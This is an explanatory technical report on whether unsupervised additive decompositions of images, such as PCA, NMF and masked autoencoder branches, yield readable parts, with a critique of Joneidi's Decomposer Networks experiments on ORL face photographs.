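# Do unsupervised additive decompositions of images yield parts that people can read, and what does spatial masking add?

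## What does it mean to write an image as a sum of parts?

An additive decomposition of an image is a set of images, called components, that are the same size as the original and add up to it exactly or approximately. Statisticians and engineers have long computed such decompositions with linear methods, the best known being principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation. More recent work uses neural networks, which learn from a collection of images how to produce the components. People use the results to compress images, remove a reflection from a photograph, or edit one aspect of a face without changing the rest.

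For some of these methods, researchers also claim that the components are parts a person would recognise, although nobody specified the parts in advance. Joneidi (2025), in *Decomposer Networks*, trained three networks on photographs of faces and, judging from the printed pictures, described the components of one network as eyes, mouths and patches of shading. Whether such a claim holds depends on what counts as a part and what counts as recognising one. An image of four pixels is enough to clarify both.

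### Pixels, components and error

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In a greyscale image each cell of the grid, or pixel, holds one number, and a larger number means a brighter pixel. A computer stores the grid as one long list, as the textbook chapter *Basic intro to digital images* explains, so a face photograph of 112 by 92 pixels (the format of Joneidi's pictures) is a list of 10,304 numbers. To add two images, one adds their lists pixel by pixel. If x stands for the image and x1 to xN for the components, the decomposition reads

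x ≈ x1 + x2 + ... + xN.

A component may contain negative pixel values. A screen cannot display anything darker than black, but in the sum, a negative value darkens the image at that pixel.

The usual measure of how close the sum comes to the original image is the squared reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between the two at each pixel, added up over all pixels. For example, a strip of four pixels that crosses from a white wall to a dark door might have the values (3,3,1,1). The flat grey strip (2,2,2,2) differs from it by 1 at every pixel, so its error is 4. Adding the component (1,1,−1,−1) reduces the error to zero.

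That is one exact decomposition of the strip. Here it is again with three others.

| Sum | What the components do |
|---|---|
| (3,3,0,0) + (0,0,1,1) | One component holds the wall, the other the door |
| (2,2,2,2) + (1,1,−1,−1) | An average, and a contrast that cancels part of it on the right |
| (1.5,1.5,0.5,0.5) + (1.5,1.5,0.5,0.5) | A shared load: two half-strength copies of the whole strip |
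| (3,0,0,0) + (0,3,1,1) | Two separate regions, with the cut in the wrong place |

All four decompositions have zero error, so a method that scores only reconstruction does not favor the first over the others. Many other decompositions also have zero error, because any four numbers can be the first component, and subtracting them from the strip gives the second.

Levin and Weiss face the same difficulty with full-size photographs in *User assisted separation of reflections from a single image*. A photograph taken through glass is the sum of the scene behind the glass and the scene reflected in it, and these two unknown images together contain twice as many numbers as the photograph. A user marks some edges as belonging to one layer or the other, but a hundred marks on a million-pixel image still give only a million and a hundred equations for two million unknowns, so the method also needs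 an assumption about what images look like.

The choice of assumption strongly affects the result. Levin and Weiss compared a Gaussian assumption, which in effect penalises the square of every brightness step, with a sparse one, which penalises a few large steps less than many small ones. The Gaussian assumption split edges into two faint copies, one in each layer. The sparse one tended to keep each edge whole in a single layer, and it recovered the true layers best in a test on 250 pairs of superimposed image patches. On the strip, where brightness drops by 2 between wall and door, splitting the drop equally between the layers gives a squared penalty of 1² + 1² = 2, compared with 2² = 4 for keeping it whole. With square roots instead of squares, the penalty is 2 for the split and about 1.4 for the whole edge.

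However, the sum of the average and the contrast is the one that keeps the whole edge in one component. The wall-and-door sum does worse than either under both penalties, because each of its components drops to zero at the boundary, which creates an edge in each. An assumption that suits separating reflections may therefore not suit dividing an image into regions.

### Autoencoders, and what "unsupervised" rules out

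Many of these networks are built from autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the image into a short list of numbers called the code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image. Training adjusts both to reduce the reconstruction error over a collection of images. The code has to be short for the network to learn anything. MIT's *Autoencoders* (2024), a chapter of course notes, points out that if the code were as long as the image, the encoder and decoder could both copy their input, which would reconstruct the image perfectly without compressing it.

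A short code still leaves the choice of components open. Suppose that in every strip of a collection, the two wall pixels match and so do the two door pixels. Two numbers then describe any strip. The code for (3,3,1,1) could be (3,1), with a decoder that writes the first number on the left and the second on the right. It could equally be (2,1), with a decoder that adds the two numbers on the left and subtracts them on the right. The MIT notes make the same point about handwritten digits, where a code might consist of the digit, its rotation and the stroke thickness, but training is not guaranteed to find that code.

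Running several autoencoders side by side and adding their outputs gives an additive decomposition. Each subnetwork that produces a component is called a branch.

This kind of training is unsupervised, meaning that the network receives only images, without the word "door", an outline of the door, or a list of parts to look for. Joneidi's training objective allows optional "semantic heads", extra terms that tie a component to a label, but using them would make the training supervised.

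Human knowledge can still enter in other ways, because people choose the number of branches, the length of the code, the penalties and the pictures. *Basic intro to digital images* notes that averaging portraits gives a face only if the eyes and mouths are in the same place. A collection of aligned faces therefore already carries information about where the parts are, even without labels.

### Constraints that narrow the choice

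All exact sums have zero reconstruction error, so the methods differ mainly in the other constraints they place on the components. The strip shows what each constraint can and cannot rule out.

Two components are orthogonal if multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives zero. Requiring this of every pair rules out the shared load, where the result is 5, but allows the other three sums. PCA requires orthogonality and also looks for the directions in which the data vary most. Dyer and Kording (2023) warn in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* that a statistical criterion like this does not always agree with the most intuitive explanation.

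Non-negative factorisation bans negative values, which rules out only the average and contrast in the table. Sparsity means that most numbers are zero. The two sums that cut the strip into regions have sparser pixels (four non-zero each) than the two that do not (eight each). Joneidi's sparsity penalty applies to the codes rather than the pixels, so it does not directly encourage components to have zero-valued pixels.

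None of these rules distinguishes the right cut from the wrong one. Doing so requires a second image and a small code. Suppose each branch is linear and its code is a single number, so it can only scale a fixed pattern. Suppose also that the wall is dimmer in the second strip, (2,2,1,1). The patterns (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1) reproduce both strips exactly, while (1,0,0,0) and (0,3,1,1) reproduce the first strip but miss the second by at least 0.18. The average and contrast also fit both strips, so the small code does not exclude them, but the ban on negative values does. Requiring orthogonality as well leaves wall and door as the only solution, because non-negative orthogonal components cannot overlap.

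This works because the wall's pixels brighten and dim together, which is less true of a cheek lit from one side. A nonlinear decoder weakens the test even for walls, since changing a single number can make it produce many different images.

Masks act on location directly. A mask is an image of weights, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies another image pixel by pixel. *Basic intro to digital images* gives the standard formula for pasting a foreground onto a background:

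mask × foreground + (1 − mask) × background.

With the mask (1,1,0,0), a foreground of 3s and a background of 1s, the formula returns the wall and the door. A fixed mask is chosen before training. The network computes a learned mask separately for each image, usually so that the masks of all components sum to one at every pixel.

That rule does not guarantee a good split. The masks (1,0,0,0) and (0,1,1,1) satisfy it but put the cut in the wrong place. Two masks that equal one half everywhere also satisfy it, and applying them to two copies of the strip gives the shared load. The mask's position in the network also matters. A mask that is zero outside some region keeps the component inside that region when applied to a branch's output. When applied to the input, it limits only what the branch receives, and the decoder can still draw elsewhere.

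### Localised, matching a part, readable

Each component of the fourth sum in the table is localised, meaning that it occupies one region of the strip and is zero elsewhere. But the component (0,3,1,1) does not match a part, because it joins a piece of the wall to the door. We can tell that a component is localised by looking at it alone, but to tell whether it matches a part, we also need to know where the wall ends, and the decomposition does not contain this information.

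A component can also match something real without being localised. Suppose the strip came from a photograph taken through glass that reflected an even grey haze of brightness 1. The correct decomposition would then be (2,2,0,0) + (1,1,1,1), with the haze covering every pixel. The pixel values are the same as before, but the correct decomposition is different because the scene is different.

Readability is a third matter, because it concerns people. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. They observe that much of the field relied on "you'll know it when you see it". They accept that looking reasonable to people is a sensible first test, but it gives no way to compare methods. In some of the experiments they propose, people must choose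 between two explanations, predict a model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the output to be different.

Here, a component is readable if people can name it, or can predict when it appears and what changing it does, better than chance and better than a control. To test this on the strip, one could show people a component and ask how the strip would look with that component doubled. Doubling (3,3,0,0) brightens the wall. Doubling (1,1,−1,−1) turns the strip into (4,4,0,0), which has stronger contrast, a change that anyone who has used a photo editor might well predict. So a component that covers the whole image and relies on cancellation may still be readable. Conversely, a component may match a real part that only a specialist could name. Doshi-Velez and Kim list the user's expertise among the factors that may change what kind of explanation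 is needed.

They also allow evaluation without people, using a formal proxy such as sparsity, and consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy. Measures of localisation and scores of overlap with outlines people have drawn are such proxies for readability.

The comparison with a control belongs in the definition because a method can produce pieces that look meaningful regardless of what the network has learned. This problem has come up repeatedly in interpretability research, which tries to explain in human terms what trained networks do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. It collects cases in which popular methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish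 Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports one such case for automated scores, which measure how well a generated description of a component fits the inputs that activate it.

Masks can produce readable parts even when the network has learned nothing. For example, a small window over the upper left of an aligned face will contain an eye whether or not the network has learned about eyes. A fair control is therefore an untrained network with the same masks, or a grid that cuts every image into the same rectangles.

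Such a control catches artefacts of the method, but it does not help when several decompositions fit equally well, as the four sums do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this lack of identifiability as the deeper problem. A decomposition is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine it, apart from harmless changes such as the order and scale of the components. If it is not identifiable, a second training run on the same faces may return different pieces with the same error, and a person who could read the first set would have no reason to take it as the explanation of the image.

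## What did a direct comparison on face images find?

Joneidi's *Decomposer Networks* (October 2025) compares three networks on one set of face photographs. The first has linear branches, the second has convolutional branches that can draw anywhere in the image, and the third has branches with fixed masks. All three use the same unusual rule for what each branch receives.

### Each branch receives what the others leave over

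In the simplest arrangement of parallel autoencoders, every branch receives the whole image. In Joneidi's arrangement, branch i receives a residual, which is the image minus the scaled outputs of all the other branches:

r_i = x − Σ_{j≠i} σ_j x̂_j.

Here x̂_j is the current output of branch j, and σ_j is a nonnegative weight that scales it. Branch i encodes and decodes r_i and replaces its old output with the new one, which is then used to compute the next branch's residual. The final reconstruction is the sum of the scaled outputs σ_i x̂_i, so these are the components.

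This scheme is called the Gauss–Seidel method in numerical analysis, and it updates one unknown at a time using the latest values of the rest. Joneidi "unrolls" the updates, treating them as successive layers of one network, so that training can adjust the encoders and decoders through all of them.

The strip (3,3,1,1), with its bright wall and dark door, illustrates the rule. In this example, one branch can only scale the flat pattern (1,1,1,1), the other can only scale the wall pattern (1,1,0,0), and both weights equal 1. The flat branch goes first and receives the whole strip, because the other branch has drawn nothing yet. Its best fit is 2, the average brightness. That leaves (1,1,−1,−1) for the wall branch, whose best fit is 1. In the second round, the flat branch receives (2,2,1,1), and its best fit drops to 1.5.

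| Round | Amount of flat pattern | Amount of wall pattern | Sum | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | (3,3,2,2) | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | (3,3,1.5,1.5) | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.75 | (3,3,1.25,1.25) | 0.125 |

The amounts approach 1 and 2, which gives the exact sum (1,1,1,1) + (2,2,0,0).

Joneidi writes that the rule enforces "explicit competition among components" and that meaningful components result. The example shows some competition, since the flat branch loses brightness that the wall branch can account for better. But the result is an even haze and a brighter wall, not a wall and a door. The rule divides an image among whatever patterns the branches have and does not affect whether those patterns are parts. It also leaves some duplicates in place. Two branches that each draw a half-strength copy of the strip will not change, because the residual of each is exactly the copy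 it draws.

For each image, Joneidi uses non-negative least squares to find the weights σ that minimize the reconstruction error given the branch outputs. The weights therefore differ between images and, like the codes, carry information about the image. The training loss adds two penalties to the reconstruction error, one for codes that are not sparse and one for components that overlap. Training alternates between solving for the weights with the branches fixed and adjusting the branches with the weights fixed.

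Joneidi presents the network as the first semantic autoencoder with an "all-but-one" residual, though matrix methods have long used the same residual. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) describes one such method, hierarchical alternating least squares, which fits each component to the data minus all the other components and then replaces any negative values with zero. It goes back to a doctoral thesis by Rasmus Bro, and several groups rediscovered it under different names. That algorithm fits fixed patterns to a whole collection of images, whereas Joneidi replaces each pattern with a trainable network. Replacing negative values with zero also makes the older algorithm a non-negative method. Without that step, the same updates would perform ordinary least squares and would not discourage whole-face components.

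### The photographs

Joneidi used a set of faces that researchers still often call by its old name, ORL. According to AT&T Laboratories Cambridge's *The Database of Faces* (2002), the laboratory took the pictures between April 1992 and April 1994 for a face recognition project with Cambridge University's engineering department. The set has 400 photographs, ten of each of 40 people. Each is 112 pixels high and 92 wide, with 256 levels of grey.

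The people sit upright and face the camera against a dark, even background. For some of them, lighting, expression and details such as glasses vary. The laboratory allowed some side movement, so an eye does not fall on the same pixels in every picture. The folders record who is in each photograph, but not where the eyes or mouth are.

All the pictures share a dark background and the shape of the head, and lighting changes large areas of the face at once, so a component that covers the whole face can reduce the error a good deal. Parts that shift from picture to picture are harder for a linear branch to capture, because it has to put its pattern in the same place every time. The set has no outlines of facial parts, so anyone checking whether a component matches a mouth has to draw the outlines first.

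Joneidi optionally halved the height and width of the pictures, leaving 2,576 pixels in each. He also standardised the pixel values to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

### What the three kinds of branch produced

In the first experiment, each branch was linear and of rank one, so it could only scale one fixed pattern. It could make the pattern stronger, weaker or negative, but could not move it or change its shape. The resulting patterns resembled those PCA gives for faces, with light and dark areas spread over the whole head.

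The second experiment replaced the linear branches with three-layer convolutional ones. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image, and with several layers a branch can produce a different component for each photograph. Every component still kept traces of the whole face, so the extra flexibility did not divide the face into separate parts, even though each branch received only what the others had left over.

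In the third experiment, each branch had a fixed Gaussian mask, a weighting that is strongest at its centre and fades smoothly with distance. This time the components were local pieces, which Joneidi described as eyes, a mouth or shading.

The contrast between the second and third results is the most useful finding in the paper, and it is believable even from pictures alone because a trace of the whole face is easy to see. This contrast supports the claim that the masked components are localised. It is less certain that they match parts of the face, because the masks alone may have put an eye in one of the pieces. Shading is also not a part of a face in the way an eye is, and when the list of labels includes both, few local patches would go unlabelled.

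### Do the linear branches find principal components?

Joneidi likens the linear network to PCA. The comparison holds for the branches taken together, but not for each branch on its own.

The branches have patterns d_1 to d_N, and we assume that none of these is a combination of the others. The branches have settled on an image x when no branch can reduce the error by rescaling its own pattern. The remaining error is then orthogonal to each d_i, and so to every combination of the patterns, which makes the reconstruction the closest image to x that any combination can reach. That closest image depends only on the space the patterns span, which is the set of all their combinations. Two sets of patterns that span the same space therefore have the same error on every image.

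To minimise the error over a collection, training has to find the best space, and for N patterns the best space is the one that the first N principal directions span. But those directions are only one of infinitely many sets of patterns that span it. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives the algebra in one line. Let the columns of a matrix W be orthogonal patterns of length one, so that the reconstruction of x is WWᵀx. Rotating the patterns replaces W with WQ, where Q is a matrix for which QQᵀ is the identity, and then

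(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ.

Rotating the components changes the codes but leaves each input's reconstruction the same. On the strip, the average and contrast patterns, scaled to length one, have the codes 4 and 2. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives the wall and door patterns, with codes of about 4.24 and 1.41. Both pairs reconstruct (3,3,1,1) exactly. The same appendix also proves that a linear predictor that uses all the codes loses no predictive power in the rotation, but a single code, which is what people rely on when they read components one at a time, may lose much of it.

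This is an old result about linear autoencoders. Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, builds on it by showing how to recover the principal directions from the trained weights in a further step. Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023), in *σ-PCA*, attribute it to the symmetry of the loss, in which "no component is favoured over the other".

Joneidi's overlap penalty does not break that symmetry. It favors orthogonal patterns, and these stay orthogonal when rotated, so every rotation does equally well. The order in which the branches take turns doesn't break the symmetry either, because any set of orthogonal patterns settles in a single round. At most, the overlap penalty narrows the choice from all mixtures of the patterns to rotations. According to *PCAE* (2026), an equal penalty on the squared weights of a linear autoencoder does the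 same.

The sparsity penalty, by contrast, can change when the patterns rotate. It is usually the sum of the absolute values of the codes. For the strip (3,3,1,1), the total is 6 with average and contrast and about 5.7 with wall and door. For the dimmer strip (2,2,1,1), it is 4 with average and contrast and about 4.2 with wall and door. The pair with the lower penalty therefore depends on the strip. Over a collection of faces, the penalty would favour directions along which most codes are close to zero, which need not be the principal ones. Shrinking a network's codes and enlarging its patterns to compensate can also remove much of the penalty, unless the patterns have a fixed size.

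A training rule can single out the principal directions only if it treats the branches unequally. One such rule is nested dropout, which switches off all codes after a randomly chosen position during training. Suppose a collection varies with a variance of 9 along one direction and 1 along another. With both codes available, the two principal directions leave no error, and neither does the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. With only the first code, the first principal direction leaves an average error of 1, while the rotated one leaves 5 because it captures only half of the total variance. Training therefore favors the first principal direction for the first branch.

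In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) analyse a version of nested dropout and another remedy, which penalises the weights of each branch by a different amount. The branch with the smallest penalty then takes the direction of greatest variance. They prove that the unequal penalties lead to the principal directions in order, provided that the variances differ and the penalties are not too large. Training finds the right space quickly but then rotates the patterns towards the right directions very slowly, hence the "eventually" in the title. The rotation gets even slower as the number of patterns grows. It hardly changes the loss, so a network can have a reconstruction error close to that of PCA long before its patterns are the principal ones. Bao and colleagues also give a faster update rule that corrects the rotation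 directly.

*EigenGame* (2020) instead builds the order into the objectives. It treats each direction as a player in a game, with an objective that depends only on the players ranked above it. The principal directions are then the only strict Nash equilibrium, the only arrangement in which any player who changes direction alone does worse. Joneidi's residual has no such ranking, because it subtracts the outputs of all the other branches. The branches would be ranked if each residual subtracted only the outputs of earlier branches (j < i instead of j ≠ i) and each branch were trained to reduce the error in its own residual. The first branch would then take the direction of greatest variance, the second the direction of greatest remaining variance, and so on.

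Kanavati and colleagues explain that even exact PCA cannot separate directions along which the data vary equally, because any rotation among them is as good as any other.

None of this could show up in printed pictures, because a mixture of several whole-face patterns is usually another whole-face pattern, and a viewer cannot tell whether it is a principal direction or a rotated one. The possible rotation does mean that the linear baseline's patterns are not identifiable, so an interpretation of any single ghostly face might not hold after retraining. This may matter little for the question of readable parts, since principal directions are not facial parts anyway.

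The remedies also do little for the other two networks. According to *PCAE*, the penalties and modified losses that recover principal directions in linear autoencoders do not extend to nonlinear ones. Schreiber, Berry and Ahmed (2026) likewise observe in *Orthogonal Dendritic Intrinsic Networks* that deep autoencoders seldom have orthogonal codes ranked by variance, and they propose a new architecture to obtain such codes.

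### Non-negative weights do not prevent cancellation

The components can subtract from one another even though the weights σ cannot be negative, because the branch outputs can be positive or negative. The outputs have to reproduce standardised pixels, which take both signs.

The strip (3,3,1,1) has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so standardising it gives (1,1,−1,−1). One exact decomposition is (1,1,0,0) + (0,0,−1,−1), in which each component stays in its own region. Another is (2,2,0,0) + (−1,−1,−1,−1), in which the second component cancels half of the first on the left. Both decompositions have weights of 1, so the rule on σ allows both.

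The rule has even less effect on linear branches. For example, a branch with the pattern (1,1,−1,−1) can match a strip that is dark on the left and bright on the right by making its code negative, which reverses the pattern while its weight stays positive.

The matrix method with the most similar rule is semi-non-negative factorisation, which allows negative values in the data and the patterns but not in the coefficients that multiply the patterns. *A deep matrix factorization method for learning attribute representations* (2015) interprets it as a soft form of clustering, in which each pattern acts as a cluster centre and the coefficients measure how well an image fits each cluster. If the coefficients must also be orthogonal, each image has only one positive coefficient, and the method becomes the standard clustering algorithm k-means. For photographs of faces, a cluster centre is a typical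 whole face, so banning negative coefficients gives no reason to expect separate parts such as eyes and mouths. Joneidi's linear branches lack even this ban, because their codes can change sign.

### Measurements the paper lacks

Joneidi supports the three results with pictures and gives no reconstruction errors. PCA has the lowest error of any linear method with the same number of components, as Plaut notes, so comparing the linear network's error with PCA's would show how close the branches came to the principal space. Checking whether they had found the principal directions would also require the angle between each branch's pattern and the direction it supposedly represents. For the masked network, the error would show how much the masks reduce accuracy, which matters because local pieces are less impressive if together they leave out much of the face.

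There is also no score for localisation. One could compute the share of a component's summed squared pixel values that falls within a small window. Doing this for all three networks would quantify the contrast between whole faces and local pieces, and would show whether the convolutional components were at least somewhat more local than the linear ones.

Joneidi did not ask other people to name the components or to pick a masked component's label from a list. He also reports no repeated runs, so it is unknown whether a branch that produced a mouth would do so again from a different random start. A fixed mask would probably keep the branch in the same region, but what it produced there could still change.

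The comparison also omits non-negative methods, although Joneidi cites the standard work on non-negative factorisation and others had already tested it on the same photographs. In *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, Hoyer found that the plain method produced whole-face components, and that requiring sparse components produced parts. *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2016) reports that an autoencoder that discourages negative weights also learned facial parts from this set. Without a non-negative baseline, the three experiments cannot show whether masks do anything that constraints on sign or sparsity would not.

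All the results come from 400 photographs of 40 people in one pose. Joneidi does not test the networks on other kinds of images, where the same position might show a wheel in one picture and the sky in the next. No one appears to have independently replicated the results.

Joneidi also proposes using the components to edit images, but doesn't demonstrate any edits. The simplest edit would be to change one weight σ_i and add the components up again. If the component is a mouth and nothing else, the mouth should become stronger or fainter while the rest of the face stays the same. If other components had been cancelling part of it, they would no longer cancel it exactly, and marks would appear elsewhere. Showing a few edited faces to people who had first predicted the change would have tested the labels far better than the pictures of the components do.

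## Do linear methods find parts?

A linear method makes each component by scaling a fixed pattern, called a basis image. Joneidi's linear branches produced whole-face patterns, and PCA does too, for a reason that has little to do with faces. Other linear methods restrict the signs of the numbers in a basis image or the pixels it may use. On some photographs, these restrictions lead to pieces that look like eyes and mouths.

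### Why principal components cover the whole image

Suppose every image in a collection consists of a left half and a right half, each of a single brightness, so that two numbers describe it. After we subtract the average image, the covariance matrix of the two numbers is

C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

Each half has a variance of 2, and the covariance of 1 means the halves tend to brighten and dim together. PCA finds the unit-length pattern u along which the images vary most. The variance along u is uᵀCu, where C is the covariance matrix, and maximising it with the length fixed gives Cu = λu. The principal patterns are therefore the eigenvectors of C, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its pattern.

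With only two numbers, we can check every direction. For u = (cos θ, sin θ), the variance is 2 + sin 2θ. Each half alone (θ = 0 or 90 degrees) has a variance of 2. The maximum is 3, at 45 degrees, where the component is left plus right with equal weights. The second component must be orthogonal to the first, so it is left minus right, with a variance of 1. Neither component is a single half of the image, but they compress the images well. Keeping only left plus right leaves an average squared error of 1, while keeping only the left half leaves 2.

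Even if the covariance were only 0.01, the variance would be 2 + 0.01 sin 2θ, and the maximum would still be at 45 degrees. When one half varies more than the other, the components tilt towards the halves, but they align with them only if the covariance is exactly zero.

The same happens with many pixels. Suppose every pair of pixels has a positive covariance, as it might if changes in lighting affected the whole picture. The Perron–Frobenius theorem then implies that the first principal pattern has the same sign at every pixel. All later patterns must be orthogonal to it, so they must have both positive and negative values. PCA therefore gives one pattern that covers the whole image and later patterns that add brightness in some places and remove it in others, though real faces fit this description only roughly.

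### Eigenfaces

In *Application of the Karhunen-Loève Procedure for the Characterization of Human Faces*, Kirby and Sirovich (1990) applied PCA, also known as the Karhunen-Loève procedure, to 100 photographs of men at Brown University. They lined up the eyes and the midline of each face and cropped the pictures to an oval around the eyes, nose and mouth. They also added the mirror image of every photograph, which makes the left and right sides of the collection statistically identical, like the two halves in the example. Every component is then either even (the same on both sides) or odd (opposite in sign on the two sides). Describing a change in the left eye alone therefore takes at least one even and one odd component, which add on the left and cancel on the right.

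Judging from the printed pictures, the leading patterns were still nearly even or odd without the mirror images. According to Kirby and Sirovich, one of the leading odd patterns probably reflected uneven lighting in the room, so an important component in a set of faces need not describe the face at all. The components still compressed faces well. Fifty of them reconstructed ten faces from outside the collection with an average error of 3.68 per cent.

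Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, used these patterns to identify people. They called them eigenfaces, described them as ghostly faces, and warned that they need not correspond to eyes, ears or noses. A shortcut in their calculation helps explain why the patterns look like ghostly faces. The covariance matrix of 16,384-pixel images is inconveniently large, but with only 16 photographs one can solve a 16 by 16 problem instead and build each eigenface as a weighted sum of the photographs, after subtracting their average from each. A weighted sum of whole faces usually looks like a face, because leaving only a mouth would require weights that cancel everything else. Their system recognised a person by comparing lists of weights, so it did not need anyone to read the patterns.

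### Independence does not help much

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for codes that are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. This is a stronger condition than in PCA, where the codes are only uncorrelated. When variances are equal, PCA leaves open the choice between rotated sets of patterns. Requiring independence can settle that choice if the codes do not follow a Gaussian distribution.

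But independence is a poor description of parts. Independent quantities have zero covariance, and the two halves in the example have a covariance of 1, so ICA with independent codes cannot return them. The eyes and mouth of a face are also dependent, because they appear together and under the same light. Donoho and Stodden point out in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* that if an arm can be up or down, its presence in one position rules out the other, so the codes for the two positions depend on each other.

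On faces, ICA with independent codes gives whole-face patterns. Making the basis images independent instead gives more local patterns, but each face still uses all of them, with positive and negative amounts cancelling. Some versions of ICA also aim for non-negative codes, but Hoyer notes that they don't enforce this and seldom achieve it completely on real data.

### Banning negative values

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) rules out cancellation altogether. We store the collection as a matrix V, with one image in each column, and approximate it as

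V ≈ WH,

where neither W nor H contains negative numbers. The columns of W are the basis images. Each column of H lists how much of every basis image goes into one photograph.

Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed two simple procedures for finding W and H, one of which reduces the squared error. It starts from random positive numbers and alternates between two updates:

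H ← H ⊗ (WᵀV) ⊘ (WᵀWH)

W ← W ⊗ (VHᵀ) ⊘ (WHHᵀ).

The symbols ⊗ and ⊘ stand for multiplying and dividing entry by entry. In each fraction, the numerator uses the real images and the denominator uses the current reconstruction, so an entry grows where the reconstruction is too weak and shrinks where it is too strong. Each fraction is non-negative, so multiplying by it cannot make an entry negative.

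For example, the strip (3,3,1,1) from the start of the report can be built from the basis images (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1). If both amounts start at 1, the numerators are 6 and 2 and both denominators are 2, so one update changes the amounts to 3 and 1, which reconstructs the strip exactly. When the basis images overlap, reconstruction takes many rounds. Lee and Seung proved that the error never rises between rounds, but this does not guarantee the best factorisation. The problem is convex in W or in H when the other is fixed, but not in both at once, so different random starts can lead to different factorisations.

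Banning negative values can favour small patterns because no basis image can remove brightness that another has added. For example, if a basis image is (3,3,1,1) and the photograph is (1,1,1,1), we can use at most a third of the basis image without making the left side too bright. At that limit, the right side still lacks two thirds of its brightness, which has to come from a pattern that is dark on the left. A basis image with many zeros can overshoot in fewer places.

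In 1999, the same two researchers had tried NMF on 2,429 frontal views of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels and aligned by hand. They compared it with PCA and vector quantisation, using 49 basis images for each method. PCA gave eigenfaces. Vector quantisation, which represents each photograph by a single basis image, gave 49 typical whole faces. NMF gave small patches, which they described as versions of mouths, noses and other parts in various shapes and places. Representing many faces takes several versions of the mouth because a linear basis image, like Joneidi's linear branches, cannot move.

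The evidence that these patches were parts was a printed grid of 49 small pictures. Such a grid shows clearly that the patches are local, unlike PCA's components. It is weaker evidence that a given patch is a nose, because nobody compared the patches with outlines of facial features or asked other people to name them.

The two researchers did not claim that non-negativity was sufficient for learning parts. They did not expect the method to work on objects seen from very different angles or on bodies whose limbs move a lot, and thought those cases would probably need models with several layers.

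### The same method on less well aligned faces

Two years later, *Learning Spatially Localized, Parts-Based Representation* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2001) reported a counterexample on ordinary frontal faces. It applied NMF to the ORL photographs, the set that Joneidi later used, and obtained whole-face basis images. Hoyer repeated the experiment with the same result, and so did *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders*. All three judged the outcome from pictures, but a whole face is hard to mistake for a local patch, so the failure of plain NMF on this set is well supported.

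Li and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to alignment. The eyes and mouths are in nearly the same places across the faces in the 1999 experiment, but their positions vary in the ORL set. If a mouth can appear at many heights, NMF needs a separate basis image for each height, and a blurred whole face may reduce the error more with the same number of basis images. This explanation is plausible, but the two sets also differ in size, resolution and how much hair and background they include. Hoyer did not test alignment separately, for example by randomly shifting the well-aligned faces and factorising them again.

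Li and colleagues modified NMF, and their version, local NMF, did produce local pieces from the ORL photographs. Hoyer looked for a method that would also let the user control how local the pieces are.

### Setting the sparseness

Hoyer measures how concentrated a list x of n numbers is with the formula

sparseness(x) = (√n − Σ|x_i| / √(Σx_i²)) / (√n − 1).

With four pixels, √n is 2 and the denominator is 1. For (1,0,0,0), both sums are 1, so the sparseness is 2 − 1 = 1. For (1,1,0,0), it is 2 − 2/√2, or about 0.59. For (1,1,1,1), it is 2 − 4/2 = 0.

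The formula does not depend on pixel position. The pattern (1,0,0,1) also scores 0.59, although its bright pixels are at opposite ends of the strip. A basis image made of dots scattered over the whole face could have high sparseness, so sparseness does not measure localisation.

Hoyer's version of NMF requires every basis image, or every row of H, or both, to have a sparseness that the user chooses. After each step that reduces the error, the algorithm replaces the result with the nearest non-negative result that has the required sparseness. Hoyer tried this on both sets of faces, including CBCL, the set from the 1999 experiment.

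| Faces | Required sparseness | Basis images |
|---|---|---|
| CBCL | None | Local |
| CBCL | 0.8 for basis images | Local |
| CBCL | 0.2 for basis images | Spread out |
| CBCL | 0.8 for coefficients | Whole faces |
| ORL | None | Whole faces |
| ORL | 0.5, 0.6 or 0.75 for basis images | Local |

On the ORL photographs, the exact level made little difference to whether the pieces looked like parts. These judgements too rest on printed pictures.

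The sparseness levels can be understood as patch sizes. A uniform patch that covers k of an image's n pixels, with zeros elsewhere, has a sparseness of (√n − √k)/(√n − 1). In a 361-pixel CBCL image, a sparseness of 0.8 corresponds to a patch of about 21 pixels, and 0.2 to one of about 237 pixels, or two thirds of the image. For the ORL photographs at full size, 0.5 corresponds to about a quarter of the image and 0.75 to about a fifteenth.

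Hoyer's choice of sparseness largely determined how much of the picture each basis image could occupy, so the basis images were, as expected, small at 0.75 and large at 0.2. It is more informative that the pixels formed connected pieces of the face, since the rule also allowed scattered dots. This is presumably because neighbouring pixels tend to brighten together. The result does not yet show that the borders of the pieces match the borders of an eye or a mouth.

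In the experiment with sparse coefficients, each basis image could appear strongly in only a few photographs, so it had to account for more of each one. On the CBCL faces, this produced whole-face patterns like those from vector quantisation, even though plain NMF had found local pieces in the same data. The penalty on the codes in Joneidi's networks may therefore favour whole faces too, although a penalty is less strict than a fixed level of sparseness.

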